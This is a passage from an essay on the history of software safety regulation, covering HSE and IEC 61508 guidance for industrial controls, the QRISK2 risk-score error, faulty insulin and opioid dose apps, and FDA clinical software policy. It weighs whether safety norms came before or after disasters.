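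The booklet came years after the first digitally controlled process plants, which had been running since 1964. But for a long time companies did not trust computers to protect people directly. Brazendale explains that they relied instead on mechanical devices, such as valves that open when the pressure gets too high, and on simple electrical circuits. The Therac-20 was safer than the Therac-25 because it too relied on such protections rather than on a computer. The booklet appeared when engineers were starting to consider giving computers this protective role.

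HSE published fuller guidance six years later, in 1987. It had sent three draft documents to industry in August 1984, according to *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (Bell, 1986). That December a minister told Parliament that HSE intended to publish them in 1985. The minister referred to preventing risks and mentioned no accident (Hansard, 1984). The drafts predate the first Therac-25 overdose, in June 1985, so that accident cannot have prompted them.

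The guidelines took a company through six steps, which an HSE specialist, Jones, in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, sets out:

1. Find the hazards.
2. Decide what the plant must do to deal with them.
3. Decide how reliable that protection must be.
4. Design the safety system.
5. Audit it with a series of questions.
6. Check that the result meets the original safety specification.

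The guidelines had no legal weight, and a company could ignore them if it made its plant safe in some other way. But they helped inspectors enforce the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which required employers to keep workers safe so far as was reasonably practicable. An inspector who found a dangerous control system could suggest a remedy from the guidelines. If the company did nothing, HSE could take action against it under the Act because the danger remained.

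### What prompted the British guidelines

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) attributes the guidelines to problems that people found as computers spread through industry in the 1980s. Companies had planned the change badly, and their safety requirements and procedures for checking software were inadequate. Some installations were shoddy, and the documents did not always match the plant. The article does not name an accident as the trigger. Ron Bell, who described the draft guidelines in 1986, begins his later history in *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017) at the time when people raised concerns about using programmable electronics for safety.

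Jones complicates this picture by writing that HSE's concerns also reflected accident reports. These were not yet a systematic body of evidence. HSE's older records often had too little detail about what had gone wrong in the control system, so it had started a new log, which held about fifty reports from the previous few months. About half involved software problems, a third involved confusion between the computer and its operators, and a third were connected with maintenance. Only a tenth came from faulty computer hardware. (Some reports fell into more than one group.)

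Control system failures had certainly hurt people. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) describes an HSE book of case studies that includes a fatal crushing, an amputation and an injury from microwaves. But not every control system is a computer, and without dates for these cases we cannot tell whether a program had killed a British worker before 1981 or 1987. The guidelines look anticipatory, judging by the reasons given for them, but the evidence is less certain than it is for DO-178.

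*Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes a near miss that HSE used in its teaching. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was programmed to leave everything as it was and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred. It also had to increase the flow of cooling water just after adding a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. When a fault occurred right after the catalyst went in, the program, like MCAS, did what its specification required and left the water at the lower flow. The reactor overheated, and a mechanical relief valve opened and released the contents into the air. The company had analyzed the hazards beforehand, but no one had considered what leaving everything as it was would do just after the catalyst was added.

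The guidelines had limited success at first. Jones's *Computers in Chemical Plant* reports that HSE found the same problems in a wide range of companies three and a half years after the guidelines were published. More than 60 percent of the causes in HSE's analysis of accidents and incidents concerned how companies introduced their control systems. Jones judged that companies would probably have noticed many of these causes if they had followed the six steps. This was a regulator's opinion of its own advice, formed with hindsight, but it suggests that many companies were not following the advice.

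### From guidelines to IEC 61508

Companies that commented on the 1987 guidelines wanted a general standard for all industries, according to Brazendale. The International Electrotechnical Commission took on the work. Wilson and Black, writing while the standard was still a draft, trace it to concerns about programmable electronics, "and software in particular". The commission published the first parts of the standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. Bell (2005) described it in *Introduction to IEC 61508* as an emerging key standard in many industries.

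Like DO-178B, IEC 61508 asks for more care where a failure would do more harm. It has four *safety integrity levels*. For a system that acts only in an emergency, the level depends on how likely the system is to fail when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure each time it is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
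| 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose that a company is designing an automatic shutdown system for a reactor that could explode:

1. The ordinary control system lets the pressure rise too far about once in ten years. (The draft standard did not let designers assume a better figure unless they had built the control system to the standard too.)
2. The company decides that an explosion should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.
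3. In 5,000 years the shutdown system will have to act about 500 times, so it may fail no more than once in 500 times. That puts it in level 2.

The standard does not supply the figure in the second step, because countries differ in their laws and the risks they will accept. No one can calculate a failure rate for software as they would for a valve that wears out, so the level determines which methods developers should use to write and check the program. An HSE analysis of 34 incidents supported this emphasis on the early stages of design, since about 60 percent of the failures had been built in before the control system went into use. Brazendale warns that the sample is too small to be statistically significant, though studies of software had suggested the same.

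### Rules that earlier accidents made possible

A defender of the saying might reply that aviation regulators could act early on software only because earlier crashes had given them the power to approve aircraft. There is much truth in this. Congress created the FAA's predecessor agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. EE Journal (2017) reports that safety engineering emerged as a discipline in the 1970s and 1980s after spectacular accidents at nuclear and chemical plants, on railways and in aircraft.

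The target of one in a billion may itself come from past accidents. Rushby gives a second derivation, which European guidance uses. The generation of aircraft before software had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among the same 100 possible failures again gives one in a billion. On this account, regulators asked that new aircraft have no more accidents than older ones had.

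The chemical industry has a similar history. Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* traces the standard to an accident that killed thousands of animals and left about 200 people with a severe skin disease, a description that matches the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso, Italy. That origin is doubtful, because the people who worked on IEC 61508 refer to programmable electronics and not to Seveso. But Seveso did lead to European rules on dangerous plants, and the British version required companies that handled dangerous chemicals to show HSE that they had their processes, including any computers, under control.

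The objection is right about the institutions, but it does not make DO-178 a reactive norm. The earlier crashes explain why the FAA could refuse to approve an aircraft, and perhaps why it was quick to worry, but not why it worried about software, which had not caused any of them. Existing powers also made a practical difference in Britain, where HSE could act against a dangerous control system in 1987 under a law that Parliament had passed thirteen years earlier.

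## Clinical calculators: known errors and weak rules

A clinical calculator turns facts about a patient into a number that helps somebody choose a treatment. Some calculators do simple arithmetic, such as working out a dose of insulin from a meal and a blood sugar reading. Others estimate a risk using statistics on large numbers of past patients. General practitioners (GPs) in Britain, for instance, have used QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years.

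Researchers and regulators have found serious errors in clinical calculators, but no calculator has caused a well-known disaster outside radiotherapy, where a planning program contributed to the deaths in Panama. The FDA drafted a policy for medical software in 1987 but never finished it, and Congress has since removed some of this software from the agency's control.

### Why the harm is hard to see

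Harm from a wrong risk score is harder to notice than the burns caused by the Therac-25 or the money Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, because any harm appears as an illness the patient might have had anyway. In a hypothetical case, a faulty calculator keeps 1,000 people off statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and each has a 12 percent risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. About 120 of them will have one. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the fault caused 30, but no doctor could tell which 30. Spread over 2,600 medical practices, the number in the QRISK2 case, that is one extra heart attack or stroke for every 87 practices in a decade.

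Even a calculator without software faults is often wrong by a few percentage points. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compared QRISK2's scores with risks estimated from a database of British patient records. On average, the scores were 2.2 points too high for people aged 65 and over, and 3.2 points too low for patients from 1998 to 2001. A software fault that moved scores by two or three points would not look strange to a doctor.

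An insulin overdose acts within hours, but patients can easily mistake its cause too. Low blood sugar is a familiar risk of insulin treatment, so someone who has an episode may blame a small lunch or miscounted carbohydrates before suspecting an app.

### The QRISK2 error

The first QRISK calculator appeared in 2007, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*. QRISK2 followed in 2008 and added risk factors including ethnic origin, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis, chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. GPs could use it on a website or inside their records software. The company TPP made SystmOne, one of the main records systems.

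The scores mattered because treatment guidelines set risk thresholds for offering statins. In 2016 the guidelines advised doctors to offer statins to people with a ten-year risk above 10 percent if changes in diet and exercise were not enough. Until 2014 the threshold had been 20 percent. Pulse's *In full* (2016) reproduces NHS England's letter explaining to GPs what had gone wrong.

Medical records store each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so TPP needed a table to translate between them. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP says that QRISK2 lacked some clinical codes even before TPP built it into SystmOne, and that the table matched other codes wrongly.

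The following example, with invented figures, shows how such a mistake could change a patient's treatment:

1. A GP diagnoses atrial fibrillation, and SystmOne stores it as a CTV3 code.
2. Years later, the GP opens the calculator, which fills in its own form from the patient's record.
3. The translation table has no entry for this code, so the form shows no atrial fibrillation.
4. The calculator gives a risk of 8 percent. With the diagnosis included, it would have given 12.
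5. Because 8 is below the threshold of 10, the GP does not offer a statin.

A code that the table wrongly matched to a risk factor would instead raise the score, and could put a patient on a statin unnecessarily. If the same missing diagnosis had lowered another patient's score from 6 percent to 4, the treatment would not have changed.

The fault affected scores only when SystmOne filled in the form or searched its records for patients at risk. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got the right score, as did anyone who used the website. Some of the mistakes dated from 2009.

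NHS England's letter states that TPP identified the errors in April 2016, but Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that pop-up messages had already been warning GPs of possible inaccuracy for some months. On 29 April GPs learned how large the problem was and received lists of patients. The first notice covered only scores since October 2015. In May the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, directed TPP to disable the calculator. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports the agency's estimate that the fault could have affected 35 percent of practices.

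By 9 June TPP had corrected the table, and the calculator was working again. The company estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

### How much harm it did

The regulator's final statement, MHRA (2016), calls the overall risk to these patients "low". TPP said only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their GP again, but it is unclear whether the company meant a handful per practice or in total. Three patients per practice would be 7,800. Pulse had reported earlier that thousands might have missed out on treatment.

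NHS England offered a similar reassurance, that the old and new scores differed little on average. But it also explained in its letter that the main danger was to patients whose scores had crossed a threshold, and the average difference does not show how many did.

Nobody could fully reconstruct the harm. The new scores used each patient's latest data, so a score might be higher only because the patient was older. Patients who had started statins because of a wrong score now had lower cholesterol, which lowered their new scores. The letter advised GPs to tell these patients that their correct score without treatment was unknown, and to let them choose whether to stop the drug.

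The best reason to think the harm was limited is that many doctors did not rely on the score. *Statin initiations and QRISK2 scoring in UK general practice* (2017) found that most patients who started statins had no QRISK2 score on record, and that most high-risk patients did not start statins.

NHS England asked GPs to begin with patients who were not taking statins and whose scores had risen from below 20 percent to 20 percent or more. The review went slowly. In August, *More than 100,000 patients embroiled in* (2016), a news story reposted on a patient's blog, The Low Carb Diabetic, reported an NHS England official's concern that about half of the affected practices had not opened their lists.

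TPP agreed to review its systems and consider compensating GP practices for the extra work. Neither NHS England's letter nor the MHRA's statement announced a new rule. England already had standards that should have covered this kind of mistake. In 2009, the year the fault began, the NHS issued two standards for managing clinical risk in health software, one for manufacturers and one for the organizations that install it. Now known as DCB0129 and DCB0160, they call for a log of possible hazards, a written case that the software is acceptably safe, and a clinician to oversee the work. A table that translates between two sets of medical codes clearly belongs in a hazard log. The letter and the statement do not mention these standards, so it is unclear from them whether TPP had applied the standards to QRISK2.

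### Tests of insulin apps

Many people with diabetes inject insulin before meals and must work out each dose themselves. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tested every English-language app for calculating these doses that they could find in the British app stores in August 2013. They found 46 apps, 21 for Android phones and 25 for Apple's. Two reviewers separately assessed each app using simulated patients, missing values and extreme values. Where they could learn an app's formula, they also ran a systematic set of test cases.

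Most of the apps used roughly the same formula:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate factor + (blood glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor

The carbohydrate factor is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. Suppose that a patient plans a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and has a blood glucose of 12 millimoles per liter, against a target of 6. One unit covers 10 grams or lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per liter:

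1. The meal needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units.
2. The correction is (12 − 6) ÷ 2 = 3 units.
3. The total dose is 9 units.

If the patient then decides to eat only 20 grams, the right dose falls to 2 + 3 = 5 units. But in 14 of the 19 apps that made users press a button to calculate, the old answer stayed on screen after the user changed an entry. A patient who injected the old dose of 9 units would take 4 too many. By the figures in the example, the extra 4 units would lower blood glucose by another 8 millimoles per liter, which is more than the target level.

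Thirteen apps treated a missing glucose reading as a reading of zero. In the example, this would turn the correction into −3 units and halve the dose for the meal. The main problems were these:

| Problem | Apps affected, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Did not check whether every number entered was plausible | 42 |
| Calculated a dose even when a value was missing | 27 |
| Used ambiguous labels | 22 |
| Broke a basic clinical assumption | 22 |
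| Did not reliably update the dose after a change | 17 |
| Could show a wrong or unsuitable dose for correct entries | 31 |

Only one app had no problems, but 18 of the 21 apps whose formulas the researchers knew gave the expected answers when the entries were complete and plausible. In the terms engineers use for simulations, these apps would have passed verification but failed validation, because a correctly calculated dose can still be unsafe.

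The researchers had expected the apps in Apple's store to be better, because Apple checked apps before release and Android's store did not. In Apple's store, 56 percent of the apps could show a wrong dose, compared with 81 percent in Android's, but with so few apps the difference could have been chance. Paid apps were no better than free ones. Many developers described their app as a personal project, often for a relative or friend with diabetes.

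Huckvale and colleagues did not look for injured patients and had no evidence of any. But people were using the apps, which had at least 105,000 downloads on Android alone. When the researchers checked the stores again in October 2014, 41 of the apps were still there. Developers had updated 18 of these but fixed only one of the known problems.

Users have since reported errors too. In *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, a 2019 survey of people with diabetes on social media, 29 of the 120 respondents with type 1 diabetes who used an app to calculate insulin doses said it had given wrong results. Some of those results may have come from mistaken entries rather than faulty apps, and people who have had trouble with an app may be more likely to answer. But the responses suggest that at least some of the faults found in tests also reach patients.

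### Tests of opioid apps

Doctors sometimes switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another because of side effects or poor pain relief. They use a conversion ratio to find an equivalent dose, and too high a dose can stop the patient's breathing. iMedicalApps' *Opioid Risk Tool app review* (2014) describes an early study in which Haffey and colleagues found that many conversion apps did not cite their evidence or name their authors.

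An opioid calculator may give a doubtful answer even if its code is perfect. In the review *Opioid Calculator Apps*, Gallagher (2020), a palliative care doctor, calls the evidence behind the conversion ratios flawed. For a patient who takes 60 milligrams of morphine a day, an app that treats oxycodone as 1.5 times as strong as morphine will suggest 40 milligrams of oxycodone, and one that treats it as twice as strong will suggest 30. Both calculations are correct, and a doctor who sees only one of them will not know that the other app gives a different dose.

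In Germany, Wandrey, Behnel and Tafelski used 16 cases from clinical practice to compare online apps for opioid rotation with a national guideline (*Unterstützung der Opioidrotation mithilfe von Online-Apps*, 2022). They noted that doctors could already download the apps, although nobody had evaluated them before.

*The Safer Prescription of Opioids Tool (SPOT)* describes a more careful calculator, which its developers based on Scottish guidelines and registered as a medical device. In a pilot study at one center, it matched the reference answer in 258 of 268 conversions, and rounding explained the other 10. Without an app, doctors usually rely on a printed table, and they can also make mistakes. The paper cites a review of palliative care wards in which opioids accounted for 32 percent of all reported medication errors. Banning calculators might therefore do more harm than their faults do.

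### The policy that the FDA never finished

The FDA drafted a policy on computer products in September 1987, eight months after the last Therac-25 overdose, and prepared another version in 1989. American law defined medical devices broadly enough to cover much medical software, so the agency had to decide which programs not to regulate. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes its proposal to exempt programs that involved "competent human intervention before any impact on human health". Programs would thus have escaped regulatory review if a doctor could check their answers.

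The draft never became final. At a workshop in January 1996, Harvey Rudolph, an official working on the policy, said that no software policy existed, only a draft several years old (FDA, 1996). He said that applying the law in full to all medical software would be a "tremendous burden" on the agency and on medicine, so the FDA planned to rank programs by risk and exempt the safer ones. The criteria it was considering included how serious the disease was, how quickly the doctor had to act, and how clear the algorithm was.

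When the FDA asked for views later that year, hospitals and software companies worried that it would go too far. A trade newsletter, in *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* (1997), warned readers that their records software "could soon become illegal". A group of professional organizations, including associations of doctors, nurses, librarians and specialists in medical computing, proposed an alternative, which Miller and Gardner (1997) set out in *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*. It had four categories of risk, each with its own level of monitoring. Hospitals and other users would oversee most clinical software locally, and developers would adopt a code of good business practice. The FDA would concentrate on the riskiest programs that gave a competent person little chance to step in.

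These recommendations were an anticipatory but voluntary norm. The main argument for them was that the FDA had too little money and too few staff to regulate more than a small number of systems well, whereas a hospital could see how a program behaved with its own patients and records.

The FDA withdrew its draft in 2005. Its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that the use of medical software had grown exponentially since 1989, and that the products had become too varied and complex for the draft to cover. The delay had made a general policy harder to write. The *Annual Comprehensive List of Guidance Documents at the Food and Drug Administration* (2005) corrects an earlier list that showed the draft as both current and withdrawn.

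### Exemptions in place of a policy

In 2013 the FDA issued guidance on mobile medical apps, which it has updated several times. The agency does not enforce device rules against programs that do simple calculations taught in medical school, such as body mass index, a baby's due date, or a score for how conscious a patient is. It still regulates programs that plan radiotherapy doses or give patients specific treatment advice. An insulin calculator for patients therefore formally remains a medical device.

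In December 2016 Congress went further with the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some decision software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The Act also excluded some software for health records and for storing and transferring data. The legal article *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) notes that the FDA arguably had no power over some of these programs even before the Act.

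The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in September 2022. A program could qualify only if it gave the doctor a list of options instead of a single recommendation. Critics, including a senator, argued that the law did not require such limits and that they held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

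On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position. It will not enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The agency also eased enforcement for certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who follow the FDA, report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that it did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced the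 January 6 version three weeks later.

Australia has also kept its rules light. According to the legal analysis *Where Does Responsibility Lie*, its device regulator expressly excludes risk calculators, and doctors' duty to exercise independent judgment helps shield software developers from the regulator's attention.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

Supporters of light rules can argue that a calculator only advises and a trained person decides. Thompson (2017), in *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software*, accepts that bad information can lead to bad outcomes but prefers industry guidelines to government regulation. The QRISK2 case gives this view some support, because many doctors prescribed statins without the score and existing law gave the regulator enough power to have the calculator switched off.

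However, QRISK2 is the best evidence that doctors may not catch a fault. Some of the mistakes lasted about seven years in software that thousands of GPs used. A doctor cannot combine a dozen risk factors mentally and notice that a result of 8 percent should have been 12. To find the fault, a GP would have had to check the form against the patient's history or type everything in again, which was the work the automatic form was meant to save.

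The Cures Act's test, whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, would not have exposed this fault either. QRISK2's risk factors were public, but the error was in the link between the calculator and the patient record, so a doctor could have understood the method perfectly and still received a wrong score.

The argument is weaker still for insulin apps, because the patient is usually the one checking the answer. Huckvale and colleagues note that people who use a calculator because they find arithmetic difficult are poorly equipped to notice a wrong result. Only 14 of the 46 apps showed their formula.

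Another explanation is that the rules have stayed light because no calculator has produced a disaster that forced a change. The history is consistent with this: researchers published alarming results about insulin apps in 2015, and up to 270,000 patients had doubtful scores in 2016, but neither led to anything like the 1938 drug law. But the rules would also have stayed light if the errors had done little harm and regulators had judged the risk correctly. To support the disaster explanation over this one, its supporters would need an example of a comparable country where a calculator visibly killed patients and stricter rules followed.

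The case for light rules is strong for body mass index and similar calculations, since a doctor can check the answer in seconds. For insulin apps, the main failure was enforcement. Huckvale and colleagues judged that the apps almost certainly counted as medical devices in both the United States and Europe, yet none appeared to have completed even basic registration. Unregistered apps also fall outside the systems through which regulators learn of injuries.

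## Why some tools got rules before a disaster

In seven of the ten cases below, people adopted a safety norm before the tool had caused any well-documented serious harm. Enforceable norms came before such harm less often. The gap is the year of the first serious harm minus the year of the first norm, so a positive number means the norm came first.

| Tool | Wide use | First norm | First binding norm | First serious harm | Trigger | Gap in years |
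|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy machine software | about 1980 | 1987 | 1997 | 1985 | Device recalls | −2 |
| Trading programs in general | by 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | 1987 | Crash of October 1987 | −1 |
| Orders sent directly to exchanges | by 2010 | by 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Errors by single firms | at least +2 |
| Reactor piping software | by 1973 | 1974 | 1979 | none known | Growing use; in 1979, a program error | no harm to date |
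| Finite element software | about 1980 | 1983 | none | 1991 | Doubts about accuracy | +8 |
| Fluid-flow simulation | by 1986 | 1986 | 1986, for authors only | none known | Weak control of accuracy | no harm to date |
| NASA's simulations | before 2003 | 2006 | 2008, in some projects | 2003 | Loss of Columbia; growing reliance | −3 |
| Aircraft software | 1970s | 1982 | 1982, through aircraft approval | 2018 | Need for approval guidance | +36 |
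| British industrial control software | 1980s | 1981 | none | 1988 | Spread of microprocessors | +7 |
| American clinical calculators | 1990s | 1997 | none | none well documented | Plans to regulate them | no harm to date |

Binding norms came before any serious harm in four cases, though one of them, the fluids journal's policy, bound only people who wanted to publish there. This count and the column for binding norms leave out general laws that covered software only as part of something else, such as the 1976 law on medical devices. The dates of wide use are rough.

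### How firm the dates are

Every positive gap depends on which harms are attributed to the tool. eWeek's list of deaths linked to software includes the 159 people killed when an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A jury held the maker of the jet's flight-management system 17 percent responsible. If that crash counts as the first serious harm, the gap for aircraft software shrinks from 36 years to 13.

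The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, lists an earlier candidate, the 1979 crash of a sightseeing airliner in Antarctica, which killed 257 people after a failure to communicate about a reset of its navigation system. If that was a software accident, DO-178 came three years after the first disaster. The other positive gaps can turn negative in the same way. The gap for finite element software would be −5 if the computer analysis caused the Hartford roof collapse of 1978, and the gap for industrial control would be −3 if the count included Japanese workers killed by robots from 1978 on. The gap for the market access rule would also be negative if the count included Mizuho's mistyped sale of 2005.

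What prompted each rule is more reliable evidence than its date. The documents behind DO-178, the avionics software standard, and NAFEMS, the engineering simulation association, mention no accident, although a critic could point to earlier ones. The SEC, however, did cite the Mizuho trading error.

The earliest British deaths from computer-controlled machinery in MacKenzie's list date from 1988, which suggests that HSE's 1981 booklet of guidelines on industrial computers came before any such death. But MacKenzie had systematic British records for only limited periods, so the list could be missing an earlier death.

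The count of seven out of ten is not a rate, because it would change if trading were treated as one case instead of two or if another industry were added. Most of the cases are American or British, and all are well documented, usually because a regulator, a court or a professional society took an interest. Programs that had neither a norm nor an accident leave little evidence, and so do accidents that a norm prevented.

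### What might explain an early norm

A regulator's power to refuse approval seems to explain which norms were binding better than it explains which were early. Aircraft software fits the idea that this power leads to early norms. Manufacturers could not sell an airliner until the FAA was satisfied, so they had a strong reason to help settle what evidence would satisfy it. But the FDA also had the power to keep the Therac-25 off the American market, and it had no guidance on software when it cleared the machine. NAFEMS published its benchmarks without a regulator behind it.

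A norm is easy to apply when the correct answer is known. A company can check in an afternoon whether its finite element program approaches 92.7 megapascals on the NAFEMS plate test. But somebody also needs a reason to run the test. The right dose of insulin for a given meal follows from a short formula, and developers still put dozens of faulty calculators on sale. DO-178, the guidance for aircraft software, came early even without an easy test, since nobody can test a program for a billion hours.

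*Social Control of Technological Risks* offers an explanation based on who runs the technology. Nuclear power and civil aviation are complex, and their worst failures are hard to predict. But the organizations that run them are relatively few and technically competent, and almost nobody opposes strict control in principle. Engineers can therefore build in several layers of protection without fully understanding the risk. The article adds that a low death toll over a few decades does not prove that a rare risk is well managed.

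Aircraft software fits this account, but the Therac-25 does not. Few hospitals used the machine, and their physicists were experts, but at first they did not know about each other's accidents. Expert buyers may be of little help to each other until they can share what they know.

The same article argues that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. When the market crashed in 1987, for example, computers were not new to finance, but few people had considered what would happen if many large funds sold by the same formula. The Therac-25 is again the exception, because the danger of a radiation overdose was already well known.

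### Harm that nobody can see

Makers and regulators might also act early when they expect harm to be sudden and easy to trace, as in an airliner crash, because they know who will be blamed. The fluids journal is a counterexample, because a slightly inaccurate paper seldom causes harm that anyone could trace to it.

There is better evidence that hidden harm delays a response. MacKenzie describes how staff at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in England gave about 1,000 cancer patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1991. In the treatment they received, the source of the beam is closer to the skin than usual, so the machine has to deliver less. Staff had always made this correction by hand. They continued to do so after the hospital began using a planning program that already made it. Suppose that the correction is 20 percent:

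1. The program reduces an uncorrected figure of 100 units to 80, which is right.
2. The staff, not knowing this, take off another 20 percent and get 64.
3. The patient receives 64 units instead of 80, a fifth too little.

The hospital discovered the mistake only when it installed a new planning system. An investigation found that the underdoses might have harmed 492 patients, 401 of whom had since died. Doctors estimated that the error had caused tens of deaths rather than hundreds. Those deaths were hard to identify because many of the patients would have died of cancer anyway. The Therac-25 burned the patients it overdosed, so someone asked questions within days. The underdosing began three years before the first Therac-25 overdose and continued for more than four years after the last one.

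Near-miss reports can prompt a rule before any harm is visible, as a plant owner's report to the regulator did in the reactor piping case. MacKenzie writes that independent reporting systems make an industry safer, especially if they collect incidents as well as accidents, promise confidentiality and no blame, and publicize the results. Civil aviation has such a system. But reports lead to a norm only if somebody treats them as warnings, and NASA took its own record of foam strikes as reassurance.

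### Authority borrowed from older disasters

Someone who believes the saying could accept all the early dates and still argue that the rules resulted from older disasters. Air crashes led to the FAA's power to approve aircraft, and Congress created the SEC after the stock market crash of 1929. MacKenzie observes that computers usually come under their industry's existing regulator, whose history strongly influences how it treats them.

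Littlewood and colleagues found signs that the safety arguments one British industry accepted for its computers might not be acceptable in another. This would be expected if each industry's rules came out of its own past, though industries also face different risks and may need different arguments for that reason.

Regulators' existing powers cannot fully explain why some tools got rules before a disaster. NAFEMS and the fluids journal had no such powers to draw on. The FDA had ample authority, much of it gained after drugs killed people, but was still late to set rules for software. The NRC shut down the five reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed before the United States had a commercial nuclear power plant.

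Stress analysis comes closest to a natural experiment, because engineers used similar programs in the nuclear and offshore industries, which had very different regulators. Benchmarks appeared in both industries without a disaster, but only the nuclear regulator, the NRC, could make companies use them. This suggests that the benchmarks came from foresight and that their use depended on a regulator's existing authority. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor accident could do far more damage than a sunken platform, which alone might have made the NRC stricter.

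The minutes and early drafts of committees such as the one that wrote DO-178 would be better evidence. If members argued mainly from past crashes, that would support borrowed authority, whereas arguments about what was unusual about software would support foresight. Researchers could also compare countries that adopted the same tool at about the same time, only some of which already had a strong regulator because of a past disaster. If borrowed authority explains the early norms, the countries with strong regulators should have written theirs first, but if foresight alone explains them, the dates should be similar everywhere.

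Precautions developed in one industry do not spread easily to others. Wears and Leveson point out in *Safeware* that computer scientists have developed methods for software that could endanger people, but that developers of health-care software do not commonly use them.

### When disasters change policy

Even disasters that get everyone's attention often fail to produce preventive rules. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examined American policy on earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. The best time to make a town safer is while people are rebuilding it, but Birkland found that prevention gets the least attention then because residents and officials are busy with relief and reconstruction. Politicians also gain more from quick, generous relief than from spending the same money on prevention.

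From 1988 to mid-1996, the US government's spending on its main program for reducing future disaster damage was less than 2 percent of its spending on general disaster relief. Communities could get money from the program only after they had suffered a disaster. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped towns prepare in advance. Seattle took part, and when an earthquake in 2001 did little damage there, supporters credited the project. The Bush administration ended the project that year, calling it ineffective. It was so new that its defenders had little firm evidence to the contrary.

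Birkland argues that engineers and other specialists always care about prevention, but no public movement forms around a disaster that has not happened. That description fits the early norms for software well. Specialists in fluid flow or finite elements could write a voluntary norm by themselves, but a binding one needed legislators or a regulator that already had the power to impose one. Natural disasters differ from software failures, however, because prevention after a flood has to compete with a huge bill for relief. There was no such bill after the Knight Capital loss or the 737 MAX crashes.

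Rules can change without anyone learning much. According to a review of his book *Lessons of Disaster* (2007), Birkland distinguishes policy change from policy learning. The FAA's directive after the first 737 MAX crash, for instance, changed the flight manual but not the software.

In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues compared responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to reorganized agencies and tighter standards. In the book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), they conclude that a crisis doesn't always change regulation and that regulation can change without one. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy arguably produced no significant change in regulation, while no crisis preceded the American acid rain program, which was part of a 1990 law.

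They also quote a complaint from an earlier study that the link between crises and regulation is so widely accepted that it "remains virtually unexamined". Their own book cannot show how often a crisis leads to a rule, or how many rules arrive without a crisis, because they deliberately chose cases in which some change had followed a crisis and asked how it came about.

Lupo gives cars as one example of incidents teaching regulators something. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, which helped shift the emphasis from careful driving to cars that protect people in a crash. This is good evidence that deaths can change policy, but weaker evidence that regulators had been waiting for information, since people had been dying in car crashes for decades.

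### Counting deaths from computers

The early dates above would mean little if computers had killed thousands of people before anyone wrote a norm. In 1994 MacKenzie published the most careful attempt of its time to count the deaths. The main source was *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann and his readers had collected reports of computer failures since 1976. MacKenzie searched every issue for accidental deaths that seemed to involve a computer, then looked for an official inquiry or another independent investigation of each. MacKenzie usually kept doubtful cases, with a warning about the quality of the data, so that critics could remove them.

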